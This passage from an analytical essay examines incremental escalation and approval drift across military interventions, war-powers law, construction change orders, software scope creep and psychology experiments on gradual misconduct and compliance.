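"No illusions" is an overstatement. In his memo, McNamara gave his plan a good chance of an acceptable outcome within a reasonable time. Some of the numbers that reached the White House were also wrong. According to *The War in Numbers*, a scholarly chapter on the war's statistics, the daily figure for American dead was often well below the true toll, and Johnson probably did not understand this. Archives are good evidence of what officials heard and said, and these show that Johnson had some warning. They are weaker evidence of motive, because advisers write memos to win arguments, and a president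 who sounds desperate on the phone may want someone to talk him out of it.

The start-to-end test gives different results for Johnson and for Congress. Johnson went ahead after hearing an estimate close to the eventual total, which Congress never considered. Congress had passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution in August 1964, after reported attacks on American ships, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The wording was broad enough to cover almost anything, and presidents used it that way. On July 28, 1965, Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 troops, although he had accepted a plan for about 175,000. He said more would follow, but told a reporter that the increase did not imply "any change in policy whatever." For Congress and the public, Vietnam looks much like drift, partly because Johnson presented the decision to them in pieces.

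In June, Ball had also proposed a limit on total troops, with a date for review. He urged Johnson to authorize 100,000 troops and no more for a three-month trial, and to tell his top advisers privately that the commitment was not open-ended. Johnson did not adopt the proposal, and the force passed 100,000 within months.

The increases slowed only in 1968, when the military requested 206,000 more troops after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across the South. The request was too large to pass as another small step because it would have meant calling up reserves. Clark Clifford, the new secretary of defense, asked the military how and when the war would end and got no satisfactory answer. He turned against further escalation, and Johnson soon limited the bombing and sought talks. Clifford had previously favored a hard line on the war, so he probably changed his mind partly because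 he asked about the whole war instead of the next increment. Tet had also shaken public support, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

### Somalia, 1992 to 1993

The intervention in Somalia is the other stock example of mission creep, although its mandate changed in public. *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com, calls it a "textbook example", and the US Army War College lists mission creep among the operation's failings.

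By late 1992, Somalia's government had collapsed, and militias were stealing food aid during a famine. After a small UN mission failed, the Security Council passed Resolution 794 on December 3, authorizing "all necessary means" to create a secure environment for relief. An American-led force, with more than 25,000 US troops at its peak, got the food moving. President George H. W. Bush described the objective as limited.

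Resolution 814, on March 26, 1993, set much larger aims. A new UN force was to disarm the militias throughout Somalia and help rebuild the country's political institutions and economy. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, said the goal was to restore an entire country. On June 5, gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The Security Council passed Resolution 837 the next day, authorizing all necessary measures against those responsible, including their arrest. UN and American forces went after Mohamed Farah Aidid, the militia leader they blamed, and in August President Clinton sent a special operations task force to catch him.

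On October 3 that force raided a meeting of Aidid's lieutenants in Mogadishu. Small Wars Journal's *Somalia 20 Years Later* describes the raid as a technical success because it captured 24 people. But militiamen shot down two helicopters, and the Army War College puts American losses at 19 dead and 73 injured. Within days, Clinton announced that the troops would leave by March 31, 1994.

Adam Siegel, a defense analyst, argued in *Mission Creep or Mission Misunderstood?* (2000) that the term "mission creep" obscures the difference between troops gradually taking on extra tasks in pursuit of the original goal and political leaders deliberately choosing a new one. He called the deliberate choice a "mission leap". Somalia fits that description better, because the Security Council voted on each new aim and anyone could compare the texts. Officials could have foreseen that disarming militias would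 mean fighting them.

The operation still drifted to some extent. The council approved Resolution 837 in about a day, in response to an atrocity, and Washington moved from supporting a UN force to running a manhunt without making a new decision about the whole operation. The number of American troops also fell sharply after March while the aims grew, so anyone who judged mission creep by troop numbers would have thought the operation was winding down.

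### Libya, 2011

On March 17, 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973. It authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. The House of Commons backed British participation by 557 votes to 13. NATO aircraft kept bombing until October, when rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

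The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians in Libya had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change." It judged that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours and that the government should then have paused to consider political options. The government replied that civilians elsewhere remained in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces were attacking them, and his army was indeed besieging the city of Misrata. The same UN resolution could therefore support a day of bombing or seven months of it, depending on what one thought protection required, and Parliament did not vote again on the wider aim.

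### When an adversary does the slicing

In these cases a government's own decisions accumulated, but an opponent can also exploit the way people judge small changes. The economist Thomas Schelling explained such "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, and soon the parent is telling the child not to swim too far. Each move is too slight to justify a confrontation, and letting it pass makes the next one harder to object to.

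Schelling argued that a commitment is weak when its threat covers a continuous range of behavior, because an intruder can start below the level that would provoke a response and increase the pressure gradually. A clear line helps because both sides can see when someone has crossed it. He also thought loopholes were less inviting when the defender had a reputation for sometimes reacting when it did not need to. That reputation makes small intrusions risky, but maintaining it means occasionally fighting over trifles.

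In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman found 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state simply seized land, and 13 in which a public threat persuaded the other side to hand it over. He later found that attempts at conquest since 1945 had increasingly aimed at small areas, often ones without a garrison. This supports Schelling's view that a limited grab can succeed where an open demand would fail. But Altman counted each seizure separately, and many were isolated, so his data are poor evidence of how often a first seizure leads to a second.

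### The War Powers trigger

Congress tried to prevent another Vietnam with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or, with some exceptions, sending combat-equipped forces into a foreign country. To address gradual growth, govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also requires a report when new arrivals "substantially enlarge" a combat-equipped force already abroad.

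Congress did not define "substantially", but a 1973 House report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, explained it with examples. Adding a thousand troops to 300,000 in Europe would not count as a substantial increase, but adding a thousand to the 4,000 at Guantanamo Bay, an increase of 25 percent, would. The House report said Kennedy would also have had to report raising the number of advisers in Vietnam from 700 to 16,000.

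The House report's Vietnam example treated Kennedy's increase as a single step, although it took about two years and many separate deployments. The law does not specify a starting date for the comparison. If officials treat 25 percent as the threshold and measure each addition against the force already there, which grows with every deployment, fifteen successive increases of 24 percent would take 700 advisers past 16,000 without triggering a report.

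Government lawyers soon read it that way. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers, the United States sent fighter-bombers to South Korea. In the Department of State's *War Powers and Korean Deployments* (1976), the acting legal adviser recommended against a report because the deployment added only a "relative handful" of people to a force of about 41,000. He conceded that the increase in aircraft was significant but preferred to count people, and he warned that a broader reading would set a precedent to "haunt us in many future cases."

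Presidents have nevertheless reported substantial enlargements to Congress. Bridgeman's *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020) found that 21 of the 105 unclassified 48-hour reports filed through 2019 involved one. Her data suggest that Congress usually learns of such deployments. But a report of enlargement alone has limited effect, because only a report of hostilities starts the law's 60-day clock, after which the president must withdraw the forces unless Congress has approved.

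Presidents have also kept the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock from running out, sometimes by dividing a conflict into separate incidents. During the "Tanker War" of 1987–88, the Reagan administration reported its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as six separate incidents over about ten months, and described the later ones as closed. Yet the United States later defended its actions at the International Court of Justice by citing a recurring pattern of Iranian attacks, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*. The Clinton administration argued that intermittent fighting in Somalia did not count toward the limit, and the Obama administration said the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities".

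The US war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. On May 1, the Trump administration told Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire in April. At the time, the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship. Both chambers voted in June to halt the war, but CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* treated the resolution as symbolic. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress probably cannot compel a withdrawal unless the president signs the measure or Congress overrides his veto. In September the Senate rejected another resolution 50 to 49, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

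Ruhl's legal history, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (2026), concludes that the law works mainly as "a minimal reporting framework". Bridgeman was less critical, noting that presidents had obtained authorization for the start of every major war between 1975 and 2019, though not always for its expansion. The authorization Congress passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, for instance, came to cover armed groups that did not exist at the time. The Iran war has since weakened even the record of obtaining authorization at the start of wars.

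A cruder limit worked better in El Salvador. In early 1981 the Reagan administration increased the number of American military advisers there from 19 to an authorized 54 within weeks. In 1983 the House rejected an amendment that would have capped them at 55 unless the president reported any increase as an introduction of forces into hostilities. The administration kept to 55 anyway. An absolute limit is easy to check, and it does not rise merely because the last increase was approved. Memories of Vietnam probably helped enforce this one, and it applied only to advisers.

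### How often interventions widen

El Salvador seldom appears in lists of mission creep because the American force there stayed small. Vietnam, Somalia and Libya are well known because the interventions grew and went badly, so, like the shuttle accidents, they cannot show how often drift happens. All three were also interventions in civil conflicts. This similarity may matter, since Schulhofer-Wohl, a political scientist who studies quagmires, thinks the danger now lies mainly in such conflicts.

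Bridgeman's reports give a rough idea of how many short operations the famous cases leave out. Of the 38 reports that involved actual or imminent hostilities, 17 described operations that lasted no more than two days. This proportion can't be applied to wars, because the Tanker War alone accounts for six reports and presidents didn't report some operations. Laboratory studies of escalation don't depend on famous cases, but their subjects don't face a decision as serious as whether to accept defeat in a war.

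## Scope creep and change orders in software and construction

Construction and software projects are easier to study statistically than wars because there are many more of them and each approved change usually alters a price or a date. Researchers who have compared dozens or hundreds of projects at a time generally find that those with more changes go worse, but they disagree about how much of this the changes cause.

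### How a change order works

A change order is a signed amendment to a construction contract. Either side can ask for one, for example because the owner wants an extra room or the contractor has found an error in the drawings. The contractor estimates the labor, materials and time, and the owner accepts the estimate, bargains over it or drops the request. Once both have signed, the contract has a new price and often a new completion date. In *Quantitative Definition of Projects Impacted by Change Orders*, Awad Hanna and colleagues explain that the adjustment should cover all the productivity a contractor loses because of the change.

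In practice, estimators price one change at a time. Suppose a hospital needs 40,000 hours of electrical work, and the owner approves a hundred changes of 40 hours each. The change orders add 4,000 hours, which the owner pays for. But crews keep leaving half-finished rooms to work on the changes, and their supervisors spend whole days on revised drawings. If the original work takes 5 percent longer as a result, that adds another 2,000 hours, which none of the estimates included.

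Contractors call this loss "cumulative impact". SMACNA, a trade association of sheet metal contractors, lists overstretched supervisors, work done out of sequence, rework and rushed schedules among the causes. The Construction Industry Institute's *Construction Changes and Change Orders* (1991) adds that interrupted workers lose momentum and that crowded work areas slow everyone down. An estimator can't easily include these effects in the estimate for each change, because the disruption from the tenth change depends partly on whether ninety more will follow.

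### Studies of change and productivity

The best-known early study is Charles Leonard's 1988 master's thesis at Concordia University in Montreal. In 90 cases from 57 projects, Leonard found that productivity losses were larger when hours spent on change orders were a higher percentage of hours worked. Leonard subtracted the hours contractors spent fixing their own mistakes. A critic in the forum thread *Charles A. Leonard "Effects of Change Orders"* pointed out that this assumes the mistakes did not slow down any other work. If they did, Leonard wrongly attributed that slowdown to the owner's changes.

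William Ibbs, an engineering professor at Berkeley, studied a broader range of projects. The Construction Industry Institute's *Quantitative Effects of Project Change* (1994) reported a significant correlation between the proportion of change and labor productivity, in both design and construction. Ibbs's *Quantitative Impacts of Project Change* (1997) again found lower productivity on projects with more change, and described the existing research as limited and sometimes questionable. In *Impact of Change's Timing on Labor Productivity* (2005), Ibbs analyzed 162 projects, fitted separate curves for early, normal and late changes, and found that the timing of a change mattered more than its type.

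*Impact of Change Orders on Labor Efficiency for Mechanical Construction* (1999), by Hanna and colleagues, reached a similar result about timing. Its statistical model, based on data from 61 projects, showed that later changes reduced labor efficiency more. Hanna's later work used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to tell whether changes had affected a project's productivity at all. *Change Orders Impact on Labor Productivity* (2005), by Moselhi and colleagues, also took account of timing. Its data came from Revay and Associates, the Montreal consulting firm that had published a summary of Leonard's findings, so the study is not a fully independent check on those findings.

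In all of these studies, projects with more changes had lower productivity, especially when the changes came late. The studies are weaker evidence that the changes caused the loss. A project with poor drawings and a disorganized owner will probably have many changes, and would have run badly with fewer. Even if the changes did cause the loss, each might have done its damage independently of the others. To show a cumulative effect, researchers would have to find that the same change does more harm on a project that already has many others.

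Many of the data and some of the researchers also come from construction disputes work. Claims consultants see the projects that went wrong and are less likely to see those that absorbed many changes without a dispute. Ibbs runs a consulting firm, and *Project-Specific Loss of Productivity Analysis Methodologies* (Ibbs and Stynchcomb, 2021) is a guide for contractors who need to calculate lost productivity. Contractors' foundations paid for some of Hanna's research. None of this makes the findings wrong, but people who want larger payments for contractors helped produce them.

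Courts have had similar trouble with the evidence. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, they have accepted some cumulative impact claims and rejected others. Stynchcomb, Newland and Ibbs (2020) say that claims for lost productivity usually depend on expert witnesses, because a contractor's books rarely prove the loss. *Case Law and Variations in Cumulative Impact Productivity Claims* applied several legally accepted methods to one project and got considerably different estimates of the loss.

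AIA Contract Documents' *The Truth About Change Orders* (2023) used a database of building projects from all fifty U.S. states, so its data should depend less on disputes. But it measured how change orders affected project cost and duration, so it cannot confirm the findings about labor.

### Growth in software requirements

Software teams usually measure scope creep by counting requirements or function points, a measure of a program's size based on what it does for users. Capers Jones, in *Preventing Software Failure*, put average growth at about 1 percent a month. Project Performance International's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) gives a range from under 1 percent to over 4 percent.

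A program planned at 1,000 function points that grows 2 percent a month reaches 1,000 × 1.02^24, or about 1,608, after 24 months. That is an increase of about 61 percent, although no month's additions exceeded 2 percent of the program's size at the time. The monthly additions grow too, from 20 function points in the first month to about 32 in the last.

Measured scope growth depends on the baseline. The magazine *Baseline* reported that the consulting firm Software Productivity Research put growth at about 2 percent of the original requirements list each month, or 48 percent over two years. Under American law, defense cost growth is measured against both the original baseline and the current, revised one.

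| Growth per month | Increase after 24 months, measured against the current list each month | Increase after 24 months, measured against the original list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 24% |
| 2% | 61% | 48% |
| 4% | 156% | 96% |

Costs may grow faster than these figures suggest. Software Productivity Research estimated that a requirement added during coding or testing costs about ten times as much as one added in the first three months.

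Jones also described a three-year project that grew to almost four times its initial requirements, and a Canadian project that doubled in size. The Canadian case came from a lawsuit, and Jones (2023), in *Conflict and Litigation Between Clients and Developers*, says that his side works as expert witnesses in software disputes. These cases show how much projects can grow, but they don't indicate how much growth is typical. More recent research has not settled on a better average. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026) studies changing requirements through an exploratory case study, which cannot establish an industry-wide rate.

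### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001 FBI agents still relied largely on paper files and an obsolete program called Automated Case Support. That June the bureau hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to give its old applications a web interface, as part of a modernization project called Trilogy. The bureau planned to spend $119.2 million on this part and finish it by June 2004.

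After the attacks of September 11, the FBI decided that a better interface would not be enough and told SAIC to build a new system, the Virtual Case File. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) describes how FBI staff and contractors worked out what the system should do in meetings from January to June 2002. SAIC had to deliver a first version by December 2003 and put eight teams to work in parallel. The FBI insisted on replacing the old system all at once.

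Route Fifty (2005) reported that the FBI asked for 399 changes in one 18-month period. In the Senate Appropriations Committee hearing record *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), Senator Patrick Leahy said that the contract had been modified 36 times. Arnold Punaro of SAIC, the contractor, testified that agents would reject software after seeing it and ask for something different, and that each change affected related parts of the design. SAIC had raised concerns about cost and schedule, but Punaro admitted that it "failed to get the cumulative effect of these changes across". Because he had an obvious interest in blaming the client, this admission is more credible than the rest of his account.

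Few people at the FBI stayed on the Trilogy project long enough to see how much its scope grew in total. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General counted 15 key technology managers on Trilogy from November 2001, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. One project manager told the auditors that the scope had grown by about 80 percent. Nobody could check this figure properly, because the project had no firm design baseline in its early years. FBI reviewers had warned of the problem within months of the project's start.

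SAIC delivered the first version on time in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it, citing 17 problems. SAIC said some of these were new requirements. In January 2004 the FBI brought in outside engineers, who found 37 basic design flaws. One server's backup sat directly below it, so soda spilled on the server could have disabled both. By the end of 2004 the FBI had committed about $170 million and had a prototype that passed approved documents to the old system. The FBI ended the project in March 2005, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls Over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006).

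Scope creep explains only part of this failure. The largest change, replacing the old system, was a single decision made openly and for a serious reason. The Inspector General also blamed unrealistic schedules, weak oversight and a contract with no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. The auditors thought the FBI could have managed the later changes much more easily if it had settled its requirements first. They recommended that it freeze critical requirements before signing another contract.

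The FBI had recently built a smaller reporting system in six months for $350,000 after freezing the requirements. The auditors cautioned that this system was much simpler than the Virtual Case File.

### Flyvbjerg's rival explanation

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, thinks that scope changes get too much of the blame for overruns. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he argues that planners underestimate how much work a project will need, so later changes only reveal the original error. If a bridge's designers forget the drains, for instance, someone will later have to approve a change order for them. The records will show growth in scope, even though the bridge needed drains from the start.

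Flyvbjerg argues that estimates are low mainly because planners are sincerely optimistic or because they deliberately understate the cost to win approval. He quotes the film director Elia Kazan, whose tactic was to sign actors, build sets and start shooting before the studio could back out. By the time the studio head understood the real cost, stopping would have meant losing money and face. This is a form of salami-slicing in which the approver is misled at the first approval.

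In Flyvbjerg's data, 1,603 projects of eight types cost on average 39 percent more, after inflation, than estimated at the final investment decision. The average overrun was 96 percent for dams, 40 percent for rail and 24 percent for roads. Honest random errors should put estimates above and below actual costs about equally often, and these clearly do not. But the same pattern could appear if owners add features more often than they remove them. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both the methods and the conclusions of an earlier paper in which Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed overruns on underestimated costs.

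*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, examined two phases of 37 projects. Between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, estimates rose by an average of 19.7 percent. Final costs were 4.5 percent below the estimate at the start of construction, so change orders during construction were not the main source of these overruns. In the earlier phase, planners could have been discovering costs they had missed or adding features once they had approval. Cantarelli and her colleagues considered both explanations, and called the deliberate addition of scope "salami-tactics".

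To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to divide each overrun into three parts:

final cost − first estimate = U + A + D

Here U is the underestimated cost of the original scope, A is the direct cost of features added later, and D is the cost of the disruption caused by changes. Independent reviewers, without knowing how the project ended, would sort the work in every change order into work the original plan always needed and work added later. They would then price the original scope at the prices the project actually paid. If Flyvbjerg's theory is right, U should be the largest part, whereas A and D should be large if scope creep is the main cause. Projects with a frozen scope offer another test, because if they overrun just as badly, additions cannot be the main cause.

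The answer affects how an approval process should be designed. If U is largest, the first approval rested on a false baseline, and stricter review of later changes would mostly delay discovery of the error. Flyvbjerg's preferred remedy is to base the first estimate on what similar projects actually cost. If A and D are larger, showing approvers a running total would help more. Nobody could do this calculation for the Virtual Case File, because the FBI never defined the original scope in enough detail.

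### The cardinal change doctrine

A U.S. government construction contract normally lets the government order changes within the contract's general scope, and the contractor must carry them out. FindLaw's *The Cardinal Change Rule* describes an exception for a change or series of changes so profound that it alters the nature of the contract. The government breaches the contract by ordering such changes, and the breach frees the contractor from its obligations, according to a ruling quoted by the law firm Cohen Seglias.

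U.S. courts have judged whether changes breach a contract by their overall effect rather than their number. In *P. L. Saddler v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Court of Claims noted that 62 changes had not breached a contract in an earlier case, but said that a single change could be enough. It considered the size and character of the change as a whole. In *Air-a-Plane Corporation v. United States* (1969), the same court repeated that judges should weigh the "cumulative effect upon the project as a whole", and held that the government's many modifications to a military smoke generator justified an inquiry into whether there had been a cardinal change. European procurement law, by contrast, sets percentage limits on some contract changes.

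Like the start-to-end test, the doctrine compares the final job with the original one. But it protects contractors from having to do a job they never agreed to, and doesn't help an owner who approved every change and regrets the combined result.

Contractors can also lose the right to claim a cardinal change by agreeing to the changes one at a time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Modifications to Contract Preclude Claim for Cardinal Change* (2023) describes how a contractor, Williams, agreed to refit two floors of an office building in Wuhan for the US consulate at a fixed price. After complaining that the construction documents were defective, Williams signed three modifications, which provided about $2.0 million for work under new documents, $1.9 million for delay and overhead, and $5.0 million to settle further claims. Williams later brought a claim for cardinal change and lost because the modifications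 had already settled the changes. A contractor who wants to keep a claim for the combined effect generally has to reserve it in writing when accepting payment for each change.

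## Experiments on people who approve in sequence

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to see a change either in small steps or all at once, then compare how many in each group accept it. If more people accept it in the small-steps group, the steps caused the difference. Nobody can run this comparison on the Virtual Case File, because that would mean repeating the project with all of the FBI's changes presented on the first day.

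Few experiments have tested people who approve someone else's actions, and the best known failed to replicate. Most of the other evidence concerns people's decisions about their own actions, such as whether to do a favor, cheat, obey an order or put more money into a failing project.

### Signing off on jars of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, gave participants a job much like an auditor's. Their first study had 76 participants, mostly students. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of the money in it, which they could accept or reject. To accept an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

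The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimate stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, it rose by about 40 cents a round until it reached $14 in round 11. In the last six rounds, everyone saw the same estimates, all about 40 percent too high. Participants accepted 52 percent of them after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the jump.

Participants also had a financial reason to accept estimates, because they earned 4 percent of each one they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. Auditors have a similar incentive, since being agreeable helps them keep clients. There was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty for accepting an estimate that was more than 10 percent off. Even someone who knowingly accepted a false $14 estimate would therefore earn 56 cents and lose 50 cents on average, for an expected gain of 6 cents.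 Gino and Bazerman changed these payments in their third and fourth studies.

| Study | How participants earned money | Inflated estimates accepted after a gradual rise | After a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (76 people) | A share of what they accepted, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| Second (74 people) | The same | 43% | 12% |
| Third (73 of 148 people) | The same | 56% | 32% |
| Third (the other 75) | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
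| Fourth (65 people) | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman argued that people partly failed to notice the change. In the second study, participants judged only two inflated estimates, then estimated the contents of four more jars themselves. They were paid only for answers close to the truth. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The gradual group had apparently come to believe some of the inflation, but far from all of it. In the third study, the gradual group also decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4, and completed word fragments with fewer words such as "cheat" or "fraud".

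Gino and Bazerman offered one explanation that earlier researchers had called the induction mechanism. People use past conduct as a benchmark, so anything close to what they accepted before also seems acceptable. This is the unnoticed kind of rebaselining, occurring within one person.

The design leaves open the possibility that the gradual group was worse at measuring rather than more tolerant. The abrupt group saw ten accurate estimates before the jump, which gave its members ten chances to learn what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group saw only one, followed by two estimates that were within 10 percent. The difference matters in practice because showing reviewers the original standard again would help those who have lost track of it, but not those who have stopped caring about it.

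Oddly, 26 percent of the gradual group accepted the estimate in round 11 of the first study, but 61 percent accepted an estimate that differed by a cent in the next round. A dip in round 11 makes sense for the abrupt group, which had just seen the estimate jump by $4. For the gradual group, the estimate rose by about 40 cents, as it had in the rounds before. The second and third studies had the same dip. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants might have become less sensitive to repeated violations, but this does not explain why so many in the gradual group would lose sensitivity between those two rounds.

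### The failed replication

In February 2025 Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He wrote in the Many Co-Authors entry for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. He said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims".

Many Co-Authors is a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data. They set it up after Harvard accused her of misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four penny-jar studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

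His statement gives no sample size or acceptance rates for the replication, so it is unclear whether the effect vanished or shrank. But he had every reason to defend the finding and disowned it, so other people should stop relying on it too. The table above is now most useful as a description of what a good test of approvers might look like. The failed replication removes the most direct evidence that gradual change affects approvers, though it does not prove that there is no effect.

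The other experiment with approvers used professionals. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) studied decisions to misreport earnings, with and without a "slippery slope" of earlier minor indiscretions. The chief financial officer was either kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, or the opposite. Under the kind, relaxed officer, executives were willing to misreport whether or not there had been earlier indiscretions. Auditors who then evaluated these decisions did not react to the earlier indiscretions either. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the officer set a negative tone, although executives had been willing to misreport under the kind one.

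This is evidence against the idea that small steps lull auditors. It is also slightly worrying, because a good auditor might treat a series of minor indiscretions as a warning, and these auditors did not. But judging a written case is different from living through four years of slowly worsening accounts. Someone who reads the whole history at once can see the change from start to end, which auditors at work often cannot.

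### Cheating, lying and bribery

Researchers have more often studied whether people slide into misconduct themselves. These studies are indirectly relevant to oversight, because they concern the person making the requests, not the person approving them.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by David Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved math problems in three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. One group earned 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. A third group earned $2.50 throughout. The researchers used hidden codes on the worksheets to identify students who had overpaid themselves. Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others.

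The students on constant pay had three chances to cheat for the full amount, so practice alone can't explain why the gradual group cheated more. Welsh and colleagues thought that small violations were easier to excuse and that the excuses carried over. In another experiment, they prevented the cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat.

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, offered a biological explanation. Participants told a partner how much money was in a jar, and in some conditions they gained by exaggerating. Their lies grew over the session when lying served their own interests. Brain scans of some participants showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying with repetition, and a sharper drop in response tended to come before a bigger lie. This is evidence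 that people get used to their own dishonesty. But no group faced a large temptation all at once, so the experiment can't show whether gradual steps lead people further than a single large one.

Nils Köbis and colleagues directly compared gradual and abrupt opportunities for bribery in 2017 and got the opposite result from Welsh. Jacobs reported in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that 86 students in the first experiment played construction executives bidding for a contract. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet for an advantage, and later take the official on a private vacation for a larger one. Others had the vacation option from the start. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the vacation option came abruptly.

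If 20 percent of the gradual group had paid for the vacation, an odds ratio of 4.82 would mean that about 55 percent of the abrupt group had. That is a large difference, but it is less than fivefold because odds are not the same as probability. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger online version and in one with real prize money. They suggested that people can more easily square one serious act with a good opinion of themselves than two acts in a row, since each new act threatens that opinion again.

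Both results could be right. Welsh's students repeated one kind of act for rising stakes, and no single moment marked the change from a small cheat to a big one. The vacation was a different act from the banquet, and players who had already bought an advantage may have felt less need for another. If so, gradual change encourages misconduct most when each step resembles the last. This idea is worth testing, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

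### From a small favor to a large one

Older studies of compliance tested whether agreeing to something small makes people more likely to agree to something large. Salespeople call this getting a foot in the door. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* in 1966.

In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. Of the women who had not been contacted before, 22 percent agreed. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53 percent agreed. Two other groups helped to separate the effect of answering the questions from the effects of agreeing to answer them and of talking to the caller. Among women who had agreed to answer the questions but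 were not asked them, 33 percent agreed to the visit, as did 28 percent of those who had only talked to the caller.

In the second experiment, a stranger asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Only 17 percent of those approached for the first time said yes. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 percent said yes. The rate was close to 48 percent among people whose first request had been for a different cause, for a signature instead of a sign, or both. A different person made the second request, so those who agreed were not doing a favor for someone they had come to like.

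In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of studies and found a much weaker effect. It was small on average, and in nearly half of the studies it was absent or reversed. Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps explain why results vary. The effect tends to be stronger when people carry out the first request and the second seems to continue it. It tends to weaken or reverse when the same person immediately makes a larger request.

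Someone who supervises a long task is in both situations. In the data migration, each request continued the previous ones, which should have made agreement more likely. But the requests all came from the same agent, often close together, and people who get a second request minutes after the first may feel they have already done their part. Most of these experiments had only two requests, so they don't support a confident prediction about the fortieth.

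Freedman and Fraser thought that people who do a small favor start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed a general version of this idea, self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from what they have done. A manager who has granted ten requests might conclude that she trusts the project. The main rival explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. On this account, a manager who doubts a request but grants it anyway can relieve the discomfort by deciding that her doubts were exaggerated.

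Dissonance theory has also had trouble with replication. In one of its central designs, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people will shift toward what they wrote, and will shift more if they felt free to refuse, because then they can't blame anyone else for writing it. In a study published in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues tested this with about 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Feeling free to refuse made no reliable difference. People who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote on a neutral topic, whether or not they had felt free.

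Putting an argument into words may shift opinions, but this experiment does not support the claim that free choice drives the shift. Organizations often require managers to justify every approval in writing. They usually think of this as a check, but writing the justification might also persuade the manager who writes it.

### Milgram's 15-volt steps

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are probably the most famous example of people going too far by small steps. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men played a teacher who had to give a learner an electric shock for each wrong answer. The learner was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told the teacher to move up one switch after each mistake. All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to 450 volts.

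The small steps could easily have made people more likely to continue. If a man who has just given a 195-volt shock decides that 210 volts is wrong, he also condemns what he did a minute earlier. When Milgram described the whole procedure to a group of psychiatrists, they predicted that about one person in a thousand would finish it. They had seen the start and the end together, much as in the start-to-end test. But they were predicting other people's behavior, and they might have been just as wrong about a single large shock.

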